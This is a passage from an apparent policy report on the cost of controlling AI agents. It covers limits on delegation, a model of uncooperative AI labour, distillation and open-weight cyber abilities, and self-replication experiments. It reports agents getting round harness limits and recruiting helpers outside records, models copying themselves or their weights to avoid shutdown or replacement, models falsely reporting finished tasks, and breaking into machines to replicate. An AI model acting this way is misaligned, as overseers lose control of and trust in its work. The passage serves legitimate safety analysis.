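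Garg's session shows why coding is harder. Running his subagents in parallel took about 12 minutes, while the three that had finished would have taken about 25 minutes in sequence. But two subagents worked on the same part of the program, and each had to learn its design separately. Another temporarily set aside all unsaved changes in the shared project while others were still writing to it, though nothing broke in this case.

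The extra tokens matter for control because a checker that reads everything has to read them too. If checking uses a fixed share of the compute that agents use, checking a team takes nearly four times as much compute as checking a single agent. If the 90.2% gain meant 1.9 times as much useful work, checking would take about twice as much compute per unit of that work. This conversion is rough because a test score doesn't measure the value of an answer. A task that the single agent cannot do at all may also justify the extra checking.

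### Whether agents would hold back

An agent that creates a subordinate faces its own control problem. It has to convey what it wants, find out whether the subordinate did it, and bear the consequences if not. Some people might hope that this would restrain a misaligned system, one with aims that its developers did not intend. Such a system could not be sure that a more capable successor would share its aims, just as its developers could not be sure that it would share theirs. If it foresaw this, it might decide not to build a successor.

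The scenario *AI 2027* includes both sides of this argument. In EleutherAI's summary, a fictional model called Agent-3 helps to train its successor, Agent-4, and tries to make it follow the company's specification. Agent-3 fails largely because, like the company's employees, it cannot tell success from failure well enough. Agent-4 turns out to be misaligned and, despite the difficulty of aligning a successor, plans to make the next model loyal to itself.

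A system can also avoid most of the problem by starting copies of itself, which share its inclinations without any training. Copies with conflicting instructions may fight, as in Anthropic's experiment, but an orchestrator writes its copies' instructions and can give them its own aims. It can also use weaker models, which may have different tendencies but whose work it can check and which it can easily replace. The restraint would therefore apply mainly to building successors more capable than the system itself.

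Reluctance to delegate also applies only to systems with goals that extend beyond the current job. An agent trying to finish one task needs a helper for a few hours and has little reason to worry about the helper's long-term aims. In July, OpenAI's agents accepted help even from instances of a different model. Operators could not safely rely on this reluctance.

### A model of work that reproduces itself

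EleutherAI, an AI research organisation, published a mathematical model in 2026 that can be used to calculate how strong this restraint would have to be. It divides the AI labour used to build the next generation of AI into cooperative and uncooperative work. Cooperative work produces systems that support human oversight, while uncooperative work produces systems that are harder to oversee or correct. Both kinds of system tend to pass these traits on to their successors. The division applies to tasks, so the same AI system can do both kinds of work.

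Let *q* be the uncooperative share of the labour. It can grow in two ways. Cooperative work sometimes produces uncooperative systems by accident, at a rate *k*, which EleutherAI calls leakage. Uncooperative work also reproduces itself, and in the central case it does so exactly as well as cooperative work. Developers reduce the share by detecting and fixing misbehaviour, and *f* is the fraction they have fixed. Once human labour is a negligible part of the total, the model's equations settle where

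*q* = (1 − *f*)*G* / (1 − δ*fG*), with *G* = *k*(1 − *q*) + *q*

*G* is the uncooperative work that would appear if nobody fixed anything, and δ is the part of the fixed work that developers discard instead of putting to good use.

EleutherAI estimates *k* at 0.062 and δ at 0.7. Uncooperative work also develops ways of evading detection, so *f* depends on *q*, falling from about 0.28 to about 0.19 by the time *q* settles. *G* is then 0.2965 and *q* is 0.25, so a quarter of the labour is uncooperative. Without evasion, *f* would have stayed at about 0.28 and the uncooperative share would have settled at about 16%.

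EleutherAI treats misbehaviour in more than 10% of tasks as high risk, a threshold it calls somewhat arbitrary. Its central case starts at 5%, because developers observe misbehaviour in about 2.5% of tasks and EleutherAI assumes they see half of it. The share passes 10% about 1.4 years after AI labour overtakes human labour. When EleutherAI varied the uncertain inputs, the share stayed below 10% in 35% of simulated futures. For each of those, another simulated future had almost the same observed misbehaviour but ended badly, so a good record could not prove that developers were safe.

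If uncooperative work reproduced about 30% less effectively than cooperative work, its long-run share would stay under 10%. A reluctance to build successors would have to create at least that large a disadvantage to keep the share that low by itself. EleutherAI sees no good reason to expect one that large, partly because of an argument by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, that either side can copy whatever strategy the other uses to turn resources into successors.

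The model bears on the cost of control because it measures everything relative to the growth of AI labour. Roughly tripling monitoring as a share of all AI development would keep the central case below 10%. A company would have to make that increase once and then maintain that share. Total spending on control would rise with the amount of AI work but would not keep rising as a proportion of it, contrary to the argument's conclusion. If developers relied only on fixing known problems faster, they would have to fix them at about six times the present rate, and even extreme rates would leave the figure at around 8%, because they could not fix problems that had not been found.

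That result depends on leakage staying constant. When EleutherAI raised *k* to 0.9 to represent *AI 2027*, keeping the share near 10% required a 30-fold increase in both monitoring and fixing. The ratio would rise steeply if alignment became that much harder as models improved. The model may also overstate the share, because EleutherAI treats all observed misbehaviour as though it reproduced itself, and most of today's does not. If only a tenth of it did, the long-run share would be about 1.5%.

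EleutherAI says the model is not well suited to measuring the cost of control. The model assumes that developers never mistake cooperative work for uncooperative work, so it leaves out the cost of false alarms. As the earlier example of the AI checker showed, false alarms can take up most of the human reviewers' time. The threefold figure is best read as an estimate of the extra monitoring effort, not its price.

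### Limits on starting agents

Operators can limit delegation in several ways, most of which cost little. The table gives the cost class of each, with "per-model" covering any setting that an operator makes once for a whole configuration.

| Control | Cost class | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth limit | Per-model | Five levels, according to Kno2gether | One level by default in June 2026; no depth setting in OpenAI's September list |
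| Spending cap | Per-compute | Subagents count towards the session's usage limits | Token budgets, according to Vaughan |
| Permissions that only shrink | Per-instance | Not guaranteed | Subagents inherit the sandbox, but their definitions can change it |
| Record of who started whom | Per-instance | Operators can log each start and finish | Users can open each subagent's thread |
| One accountable person | Per request from a person | Left to the operator | Left to the operator |

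A depth limit is the easiest to apply, and it cuts the example from 258 agents to six. It does not limit width, so an orchestrator allowed one level of subagents could still start 50 for a simple question. Codex therefore also limits how many subagents run at once. In June the default was six, and an example in OpenAI's documentation at the time combined it with a depth limit of one. According to the current documentation, Codex chooses a number if the user does not. OpenAI's *Agents*, the reference page for developers who build their own agents, lists a setting that turns subagents on or off and a similar cap. These caps do not limit the total number of subagents, because an orchestrator can start another as soon as one finishes.

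Codex's depth setting appears to have disappeared, which matters more than the value it used to have. A developer's post on CSDN, a Chinese programming site, quotes instructions in which Codex tells an agent that any agent it starts can start its own. If the quotation is accurate and no hidden limit applies, OpenAI has moved from limiting how many levels of agents there can be to limiting how many agents are active at once. Limits in the harness also cover only agents started through the harness's own mechanism. An agent with command-line access might start a new session by running the program itself, and the limit would not count that session.

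A spending cap works whatever shape the tree takes, and the operator only has to measure total token use. If each agent uses about four chats' worth of tokens, as single agents did in Anthropic's data, the 258 agents would use more than 1,000 chats' worth, and a cap of 100 chats' worth would stop the job after about 25 agents. But a cap high enough for legitimate work also leaves room for agents to harm other people's systems, since deleting a database takes very few tokens.

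Limits on permissions address that harm directly. Under a strict rule, a subagent would receive only the permissions that it needs and its parent already has. If an orchestrator could edit files but not reach the internet, none of its descendants could reach the internet, however many there were. Software can compare the two sets of permissions whenever an agent starts, at almost no cost. When a subagent lacks a permission it needs, it has to ask a person for approval, which adds the cost of that person's time to each such action.

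Claude Code does not follow this rule strictly. If the main conversation runs in a permissive mode, such as one that accepts file edits automatically, its subagents do too, even if their definitions specify a stricter mode. A subagent's definition can also connect it to outside tools that the orchestrator doesn't have. Operators can restrict which kinds of subagent the main agent starts, but Claude Code ignores such a list in a subagent's own definition, so the restriction does not pass down. Codex also applies the permissive choices a user made during the session to subagents, whatever their files say. An operator who wants permissions to shrink with each delegation has to set a strict mode at the top and keep agents from editing the definitions, which are text files that Claude Code can write. Anthropic also lets users block the delegation tool.

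A record of which agent started which makes accidents easier to investigate. Each entry would name the parent, the task, the model and the permissions, and writing it takes almost no work. In a tree with three levels, an investigator could trace a harmful act back to the original request in three steps and see where the instruction went wrong, instead of reading 258 transcripts. The record also lists every descendant that someone may have to stop. Its value depends on whether agents can alter it or start other agents without being recorded, as the agents at OpenAI did when they recruited one another through a package service.

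Naming one accountable person for each request takes the same effort whether the request leads to six agents or 258. It may be the easiest way to give someone a reason to set the other limits properly. It becomes much more work if that person has to approve each delegation. Garg considered requiring his orchestrator to list its planned subagents and wait for his consent, but he expected to start approving the lists without thinking. He kept the requirement only for batches of five or more and for cases where it was unclear which agent was responsible for a file.

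The accountable person also needs a way to stop the agents. In OpenAI's extension for code editors, a user can stop all subagents at once when the panel that lists them is available. The web version's sidebar shows what the subagents are doing but has no button to stop or redirect individual ones.

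## Smaller models and the spread of capabilities

Depth limits, spending caps and permissions are designed for models run by the operator who sets them. Premise 5, that small models spread capabilities, is about models that somebody else runs. This spread matters only if the models are cheap to make or obtain and keep enough of the original model's ability to do harm.

### How distillation works

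Distillation uses a capable model, the teacher, to train a student model that is usually smaller and can already write ordinary text. In the simplest form, a developer sends the teacher many prompts, discards the poor answers, and trains the student to predict the remaining text one token at a time. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, call this hard-label distillation, in which the student learns only from the tokens the teacher chose.

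Soft-label distillation also uses the probabilities that the teacher gave to the tokens it did not choose. Suppose that after "The capital of Australia is" the teacher gives Canberra 90% and Sydney 10%, while the student gives them 60% and 40%. Training shrinks the distance between the two, which Tang and colleagues measure as

*D* = Σ *p*_S · ln(*p*_S / *p*_T)

where *p*_S is the student's probability for a token, *p*_T is the teacher's, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. Here *D* is about 0.31, and it falls to zero when the student matches the teacher. In their version the student writes the text and the teacher only scores it, so the teacher corrects the mistakes that the student actually makes.

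Companies that sell access to a closed model generally return text without the full probabilities, so outsiders who train on its output mostly have to use hard labels, meaning the text itself. They can also have the closed model grade answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), accounts that Anthropic traced to the Chinese company DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against set criteria, which gave DeepSeek a training signal without copying Claude's prose.

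A student costs less than its teacher because the teacher's answers already contain the results of expensive research and human grading. The student's maker can also start from an open-weight model that someone else paid to train. At an invented price of $25 per million tokens, 13 million exchanges cost $650,000 if the teacher writes 2,000 tokens in each. At 20,000 tokens each, which an agent's work can easily reach, they cost $6.5 million. That is still little more than 1% of the cost of the illustrative $500 million training run described earlier, although a maker who starts from nothing must also pay for the student's basic training.

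Training a model to a given level of ability now takes less compute, but distillation is only one possible cause. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scores 148 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks. OpenAI's GPT-5, released five months earlier, scores 150. Epoch AI estimates that Kimi K2.5 took about an eleventh of GPT-5's training compute, though it labels its figure for GPT-5 speculative. Better algorithms could explain much of that difference.

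### Three routes outwards

A capability can spread beyond its developer because the developer publishes the weights, because someone steals them, or because customers buy enough answers to train their own model, which is called distillation. Osmonbekov (2026) stresses how different distillation is from stealing servers or smuggling chips, and reports that American export controls do not cover large-scale unauthorised distillation.

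| Route | What the recipient gets | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Published weights | The exact model | Publish a corrected version, which holders can ignore |
| Stolen weights | The exact model, perhaps one that was never released | Secure the next model, if it notices the theft |
| Distillation through paid access | A different model with some of the same abilities | Ban accounts and restrict answers until the student is finished |

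Theft could do the most harm, since it could take a model that the developer considers too dangerous to release, and it could be quick. Moonshot's later model Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the learned numbers in its weights, according to The Insider's Russian-language news report *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3*. At one byte each, they would fill 2.8 terabytes, which a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy in a little over six hours. But a company has only a few such files to guard, however many instances it runs, and it can cap the traffic leaving the machines that hold them. Guarding weights is therefore a per-model control, and its cost does not rise with the number of instances.

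### How far behind the open models are

Epoch AI measured how far open-weight models lagged behind closed ones in general ability from January to May 2026. For each day, it found the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. On average, that date was four months earlier. The lag is six months if the open model's estimated score must be higher than the closed model's. Epoch AI thinks both figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, which their developers cannot optimise for, and because companies do not always release their best closed models.

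In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compares the hacking ability of two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with that of closed models. The tests were 70 short tasks and simulated networks that a model has to attack from beginning to end. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On a 32-step attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was five months behind on the short tasks and did worse on the long attack than a mid-range model seven months older.

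| Who measured | Ability | Open models | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General | January 2023 to October 2025 | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | General | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
| AISI | Cyber | Released January to September 2025 | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI | Cyber | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

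AISI tested only cyber abilities and says its results support no inferences about other abilities. A lag in months also does not show how large the gap in ability is. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had recorded, and AISI does not claim that open models will repeat them on the same schedule. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, found that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model on cyber tasks at its release but still well below the strongest closed American models.

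A distilled model may also copy some abilities and lack others. When AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, it beat GLM-5.2 but fell far behind the leading American models at turning flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain this. A distilled model learns mainly from answers to the questions its maker asked, and a company might buy millions of answers about ordinary programming without getting any about rare kinds of attack.

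This weakens the premise for the most dangerous abilities, though lesser ones can still do damage. Software developers often publish the code that fixes a security flaw before users receive the update, and in the meantime an attacker can work out the flaw from the fix. In an October 2026 report listed among Epoch AI's findings in *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned such fixes to the Firefox browser into working one-click attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. These attacks work against users who have not yet updated, and they require neither an undiscovered flaw nor a frontier model.

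Running many copies of a large open model takes a lot of hardware. Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes would fill the memory of more than a hundred gaming graphics cards with 24 gigabytes each, and The Insider reported that Moonshot itself had to suspend new sign-ups within days of the launch because it lacked computing power. A burglar with the file would not have the means to run a large population of agents. But hardware limits delay the spread of capabilities more than they prevent it. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer's graphics card matched frontier performance within a year or less. People who need more computing power can rent it at the falling prices described earlier. AISI puts the cost of a run of 100 million tokens on its simulated networks at about $85 with Opus 4.5 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek got less far and real costs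 may differ from these advertised prices. Large open models are still easier to control than small ones, because a provider can cut off customers who rent chips to run them.

### Anthropic's accusations and the replies

Most of the public evidence about distillation through paid access comes from Anthropic, which sells that access and has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from using it for distillation. In February 2026 it accused three Chinese companies of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. In a June letter to two American senators, reported by Euronext, it accused operators affiliated with Alibaba of more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. In September, according to The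 Insider's *Anthropic обнаружила 5380 фиктивных аккаунтов*, Anthropic said that Moonshot had used 5,380 fake accounts to pass its customers' questions to Claude, had presented the answers as its own and had later trained on them.

Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, alleged that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most powerful model, to build Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*).

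Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment. In July, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026), in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States*, called the American claims baseless. It said many American companies had distilled Chinese models and accused Washington of a double standard. It also argued that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones for copying to explain them. If Anthropic's claim that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release is true, it could answer this argument. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reports that researchers outside the dispute pointed to the lack of evidence about K3 and that some credited its technical innovations.

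Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, request records and, in some cases, confirmation from other companies, but it has not published the records. Even if its counts are accurate, they may not show how much the Chinese models gained. The most suggestive outside evidence is a statistical analysis by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which K3 identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. That fits distillation, but it could also happen if Moonshot trained K3 on web pages full of Claude's writing.

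If the Alibaba figures are right, they explain why bans work badly. Each account averaged about 1,150 exchanges in 45 days, or roughly 26 a day, which is unremarkable for a programmer. Only the pattern across thousands of accounts looks suspicious. Anthropic says that resellers replace banned accounts with new ones, and that one network ran more than 20,000 at once. The developer must therefore spend effort on every ban, while the buyer loses only an account it can replace. Detecting the whole pattern is more economical, and Anthropic says it has built tools for this, but any customers it blocks by mistake are harmed.

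### What lapses when others hold the weights

A developer that runs its own model can train it to refuse harmful requests, close a misused account, correct a fault in one place, or withdraw the model. All of these depend on people reaching the model through the developer's servers. AISI says the developer permanently loses these options once others have the weights. Users can remove the safeguards and pass copies on, and nobody can monitor a private machine.

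The developer can still train a model to refuse before it publishes the weights, but whoever holds the weights can often reverse that training. DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused tasks, mainly in reverse engineering, but AISI got past the refusals without reversing the training, by asking a few more times. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 helped with attacks without any pushback.

In the earlier formula, correcting a hosted model costs *k*_M once, however many instances run. A developer that has published a model's weights can still correct the model and post the new file, and well-meaning users will probably install it. But no one has a list of everyone who downloaded the old file, and the people the developer most needs to reach have no reason to replace it, since some of them want the fault. The developer therefore can't recall the model however much it spends, and the cost of control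 moves to others who must defend against the model, such as browser makers who have to ship updates faster and hospitals that have to install them.

The spread of capabilities also shortens the life of the controls on closed models. If a company trains a closed model released in January to refuse a type of cyber attack, an open model can probably carry out the same attack between May and August, on AISI's figures. AISI treats that delay as time for defenders to prepare. The refusal is still worth having, because defenders are usually least ready for the newest abilities, but the developer has to pay for new protection with each generation as the old protection expires.

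### Traits that pass through distillation

A student may also acquire traits that its maker never meant to teach it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love a certain animal, such as cats, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They filtered out anything but numbers and trained a student on the result. When asked for its favourite animal, the student tended to name the teacher's, even though tests on the text would have found nothing to remove. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026), it can also transmit misaligned behaviour.

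The finding applied only when the teacher and student shared a starting model. Cloud and colleagues' theory explains why. If two models begin with the same weights, training the student to imitate any of the teacher's outputs moves its weights in roughly the direction the teacher's moved, so the student also picks up changes unrelated to the numbers. If the student begins with different weights, training on the same outputs moves them in a different direction.

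Later work has loosened the condition but not removed it. Tang and colleagues ran the experiment on small models whose starting weights and training data they could vary. When the teacher and student were the same model, 97% of the students showed a stronger preference than any comparable control, with a median gain of 35 percentage points among them. When both the starting weights and the order of the training data differed, only 19% did, with a median gain of 0.8 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between two larger models from different families.

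The effect may also be fragile. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small addition to the weights and leaving the rest unchanged. In one test, the share of answers naming a wolf rose from 8.9% to 50.4% when the student had the same standing instructions as in training, but only to 12.9% when it had none. The effect disappeared when they trained all the weights. Tang and colleagues did find it after full training, in a much smaller model, so the disagreement remains open. Repeated distillation does not seem to make things worse. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), seven traits decayed or held steady over repeated rounds.

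The condition means that developers who distil their own models are the most exposed, since a company's small model often starts from the same weights as its large one. A rival that trains its own model on Claude's answers faces less risk from this channel, though not none. Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through filtered ordinary prose, the kind of text a rival would buy. In either case, filtering the data may not remove a trait, so the developer has to pay for a separate test of the student. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) describes a method for detecting and blocking a hidden trait without knowing in advance what it is. Its experiments used a single model and traits that appeared consistently, so a trait that appears only on a secret trigger might still get through.

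### The dispute over open weights

In July 2026, Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, shared an open letter from more than 50 companies defending open-weight models. *AISN #78*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, which warns of catastrophic risks from AI, summarises their case. The companies argue that open weights widen access and increase competition, and that businesses can run cheap specialised models while keeping the largest ones for "genuine frontier problems". They do not call for every model to be published. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued more broadly in the Wall Street Journal that limiting AI to a few companies would concentrate power dangerously.

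Open weights have practical benefits, even for control. AISI lists private hosting, freedom from a provider's sudden changes, and safety research that is possible only with the weights, including some of its own. Outside researchers who examine a model also share the work of checking it, which the developer would otherwise do alone. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July break-in, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more.

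The Next Web also quotes a critic, Papadatos, who calls this overstated and says the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities". He argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot. The Center for AI Safety likewise thinks that attackers generally have the advantage. It gives the example of a released pathogen, where an AI system might help design a vaccine, but only after many people had died. Outside scrutiny has a similar limit, because a researcher who finds a dangerous flaw in published weights cannot remove it from copies people already have.

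These positions are closer than they sound. The letter's signatories mostly want cheap, specialised models, and Papadatos objects to dangerous abilities, so both sides could accept an open model that adds nothing to what an attacker can already download. They would disagree about a model well ahead of every other open one, because publishing it would do the most for research and competition but also for attackers. Developers could pay to test how far ahead each model is before releasing it, but somebody would have to decide how large a lead is too large.

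Governments had not settled the question by the autumn. Kratsios praised lawful distillation that produces small, efficient models, but objected to covert copying on an industrial scale. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff introduced a bill to stop Chinese companies from distilling American models. The White House's voluntary scheme for reviewing the cyber risks of frontier models reportedly excluded open models. The Center for AI Safety noted reports that the White House was considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. Such a ban would restrict the American companies that use them, including several of the letter's signatories, but would not affect copies that criminals had already downloaded.

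## What replication experiments have shown

Premise 6 is that AI systems can set up working copies of themselves on other machines without permission. Researchers have tested for this ability since at least 2024, on networks they controlled and mostly by telling the system to replicate. Success rates have risen quickly. But the researchers always supplied something that an unauthorised system would have to obtain for itself, so the rates don't directly measure how often a system could replicate without help.

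### Four abilities

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, a set of tests from 2025, divides replication into four abilities. An agent must obtain a model's weights, which for a closed model means getting the file out of the developer's protected systems. It must also get machines to run on or money to rent them, install a working copy, and keep its access to the machines without coming back under human control.

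RepliBench has 20 families of tasks, each testing one part of self-replication. In one family, agents try to open an account with a cloud provider and pass simulated email and text-message checks. In another, they deploy copies across a network so that each copy can deploy others. AISI ran all the tasks in sandboxes and simulated outside services where it could. AISI's figures for the size of the test are inconsistent. The announcement gives both 65 and 86 tasks and mentions seven models, while the summary of the paper by Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues gives 201 tasks and five models.

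The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest versions of 9 of them. The score is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so an agent that succeeds only once in fifteen tries would score about 50%. This standard suits some tasks better than others. An agent loses little by failing several times to rent a server, especially if it can run ten copies of itself, but one failed attempt to steal weights might alert the developer.

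Models did best on tasks with well-defined interfaces, such as cloud providers' websites and cryptocurrency payments. They sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money, but they failed completely at the identity checks that banks use. They also struggled to set up copies that would keep running and to get model weights past realistic defences. AISI later reported that success on its replication tests had risen from about 5% to 60%.

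An agent that had a 60% chance of success on each of the four abilities separately would complete the whole sequence 13% of the time, if the chances were independent. AISI therefore claims only that a model which cannot do all the component tasks probably cannot replicate. The scores may also be too low, because some models refused to continue once they noticed that the environment was simulated, and others reported finishing tasks they had taken no action on.

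### Copying with access already granted

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) examined whether an AI system could replicate itself from start to finish. They defined self-replication as creating a separate, running copy with the same functions on a device the system can already access. The copy had to work even if the original stopped.

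The team, at Fudan University in Shanghai, combined 32 models with its own harness, which let them run commands and prompted them to plan three steps ahead. Each system had ten trials under a time limit, which was two hours for the larger models. The researchers told each system to replicate but not how, and did not intervene. They supplied the weights, the access and a target machine with basic software. The target was a container (an isolated software environment) on the same physical server. Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once. The success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion.

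These rates are very uncertain because each is based on only ten trials. One success in ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The count of eleven may also be too low, because a system that succeeds 10% of the time would fail all ten trials about 35% of the time. The trend with size and general ability is probably more reliable than the figure for any one model.

Pan and colleagues contrast their findings with those of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose tests of Gemini 1.0, o1 and o3-mini between April 2024 and February 2025 found that these models could do only a few of the key replication tasks. Many public rankings placed those models well above the ones that succeeded at Fudan. Differences between the tests help reconcile the results. RepliBench-style tests include earning money and taking weights from protected systems, and Pan and colleagues tested neither.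 Their harness may also have helped their models succeed. They showed that some models small enough to run on a personal computer could already install a working copy of themselves.

They worked mainly with open models because a copy of an agent built on a closed model would still depend on the provider's server.

### Attempts that nobody requested

A system that can copy itself when instructed will not necessarily do so unprompted. In a further scenario, Pan and colleagues tested a system that found out, while working on an unrelated task, that people intended to shut it down. In some runs it copied itself to another machine without being told to. These runs show that the behaviour can occur, but not how often it would in ordinary use. In another scenario the researchers told the system to avoid shutdown, so its attempts there are not evidence of what it would do without such an instruction.

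Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined 21 agents in realistic work settings without asking them to replicate. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), more than half of the models tried to replicate under operational pressure when they had access to Kubernetes, software that runs and multiplies programs across a group of machines. Starting more copies is an ordinary way to keep a busy service running, and the operator had provided the tool for it, so an agent that starts too many may be overreacting to its workload rather than trying to survive or spread. The copies would also run on the operator's own machines, where the operator could delete them.

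An attempt to move weights to an outside server would be a clearer sign of inclination. Air and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Meinke and colleagues in which frontier models sometimes tried to do this after learning that they would be replaced. AISI cites a similar finding by Anthropic in a model whose training conflicted with its values, and concluded in 2025 that the main barrier to replication outside the laboratory may be ability rather than motivation. This is plausible, but the evidence comes from contrived situations. OpenAI's agents had a real opportunity to replicate when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and METR found that most of them cared about how their test was scored. An agent with a short task may have no use for a copy of itself that outlasts the task.

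### Breaking in first

In a May 2026 study, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group in Berkeley, required AI agents to break into the target machine before installing anything on it, a step that earlier tests had left out. The study measured only what the agents were able to do.

In a typical run, the researchers placed an agent in one container and a deliberately vulnerable web application in another. A single prompt told the agent to break in, obtain login details and set up a copy of a model with its harness. The researchers supplied the weights, standard software tools, a harness that approved every command automatically, and a target with enough computing power to run the model. They counted a run as a success if the copy answered requests. In all, they ran more than 1,000 experiments with 22 versions of the prompt.

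The open-weight models were from Alibaba's Qwen family, and each copied its own weights. The closed models, Claude and GPT, could not do that because their weights stay on the developers' servers, so they installed an open model, Qwen3.5-122B, instead. This still counts as self-replication if the agent gives the installed model its own instructions, but the resulting system is weaker than the one that made it.

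The published rates leave out runs in which the model refused. Counting refusals as failures changes the order of the models.

| Model | Runs | Refusals | Working copies | Share of runs without refusal | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
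| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The column without refusals better measures ability, while the last column is closer to what happens when someone simply asks. Refusal is a weak barrier, though, because people can often remove it from an open-weight model, and some of the researchers' prompts described the job as a security test or a competition.

Air and colleagues stress that Qwen3.6-27B matched GPT-5.4, with both succeeding in 33% of runs, but the two were tested under different conditions. The Qwen agents used a different harness and passed the installation to a subagent, while the GPT and Claude agents did everything in one session. The samples are also small, so each model's true rate could be anywhere from about 20% to 50%. The improvement within Anthropic's models is much too large to be due to chance. Opus 4, released in May 2025, succeeded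 in 6% of runs. Opus 4.5 succeeded in 16% six months later, and Opus 4.6 in 81% by February 2026.

Much of the failure among the Qwen agents came from delegation. The 122-billion-parameter model had 47 runs without a refusal. Agents gained full control of the target in 64% of them, but the subagent found the model files in only 26%. Subagents that found the files usually succeeded. With replicating agents too, some of what the agent intends is lost when it hands a job to a subagent, and a better handoff might have raised the success rate without any change to the model.

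Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make further copies. They saved the state of a successfully attacked machine, started a new run from it, and gave the copy a new target. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19% of runs at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third. If those rates held in a continuous chain, it would complete all three steps about once in a thousand attempts. A smaller model, Qwen3.6-27B, completed a continuous chain. The researchers rented four machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India and gave one prompt to an agent on the first. Without further help, the agent and its copies took over the other three in turn, using a different weakness each time, in 2 hours 41 minutes. The researchers stopped the test while the last copy was still working. The result shows that such a chain is possible, but a single test can't establish how often one would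 succeed.

### What the researchers supplied

Experts outside the study accepted the result but questioned how far it applies. Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* stresses that the researchers told the models to replicate, gave them the tools and directed them at deliberately vulnerable systems. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply*, citing the Guardian, quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive cybersecurity specialist, who compared the test environments to "soft jelly". He thought the outcome might look much less frightening in a real company with even moderate monitoring.

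The objection about explicit instructions matters most for systems that might replicate on their own initiative. It matters little for the other danger that Air and colleagues discuss, in which a person deliberately releases an AI agent that spreads, because that person would also supply the instructions.

In both cases, the researchers planted a single, easy flaw in each target and gave it no other defences, which limits what the results show about real systems. Air and colleagues reply that the four types of flaw are common in real software. That is true, but an attacker must still find a machine that has one and get past its other defences. The agent in the test did not have to search the internet for targets, because the researchers gave it their addresses. This objection is weaker for the most capable models, since in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the production systems of a real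 company whose defences nobody had lowered for them.

An agent would also need a target with suitable hardware. The machines in the Palisade study had one or two data-centre GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Few households own such GPUs, and companies have reason to watch theirs. At one byte per parameter, copying a 122-billion-parameter model to one of these machines means transferring about 122 gigabytes, which ordinary network monitoring might detect.

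The table sets out which of the four abilities each experiment tested.

| Experiment | Weights | Machine | Installation | Staying in place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
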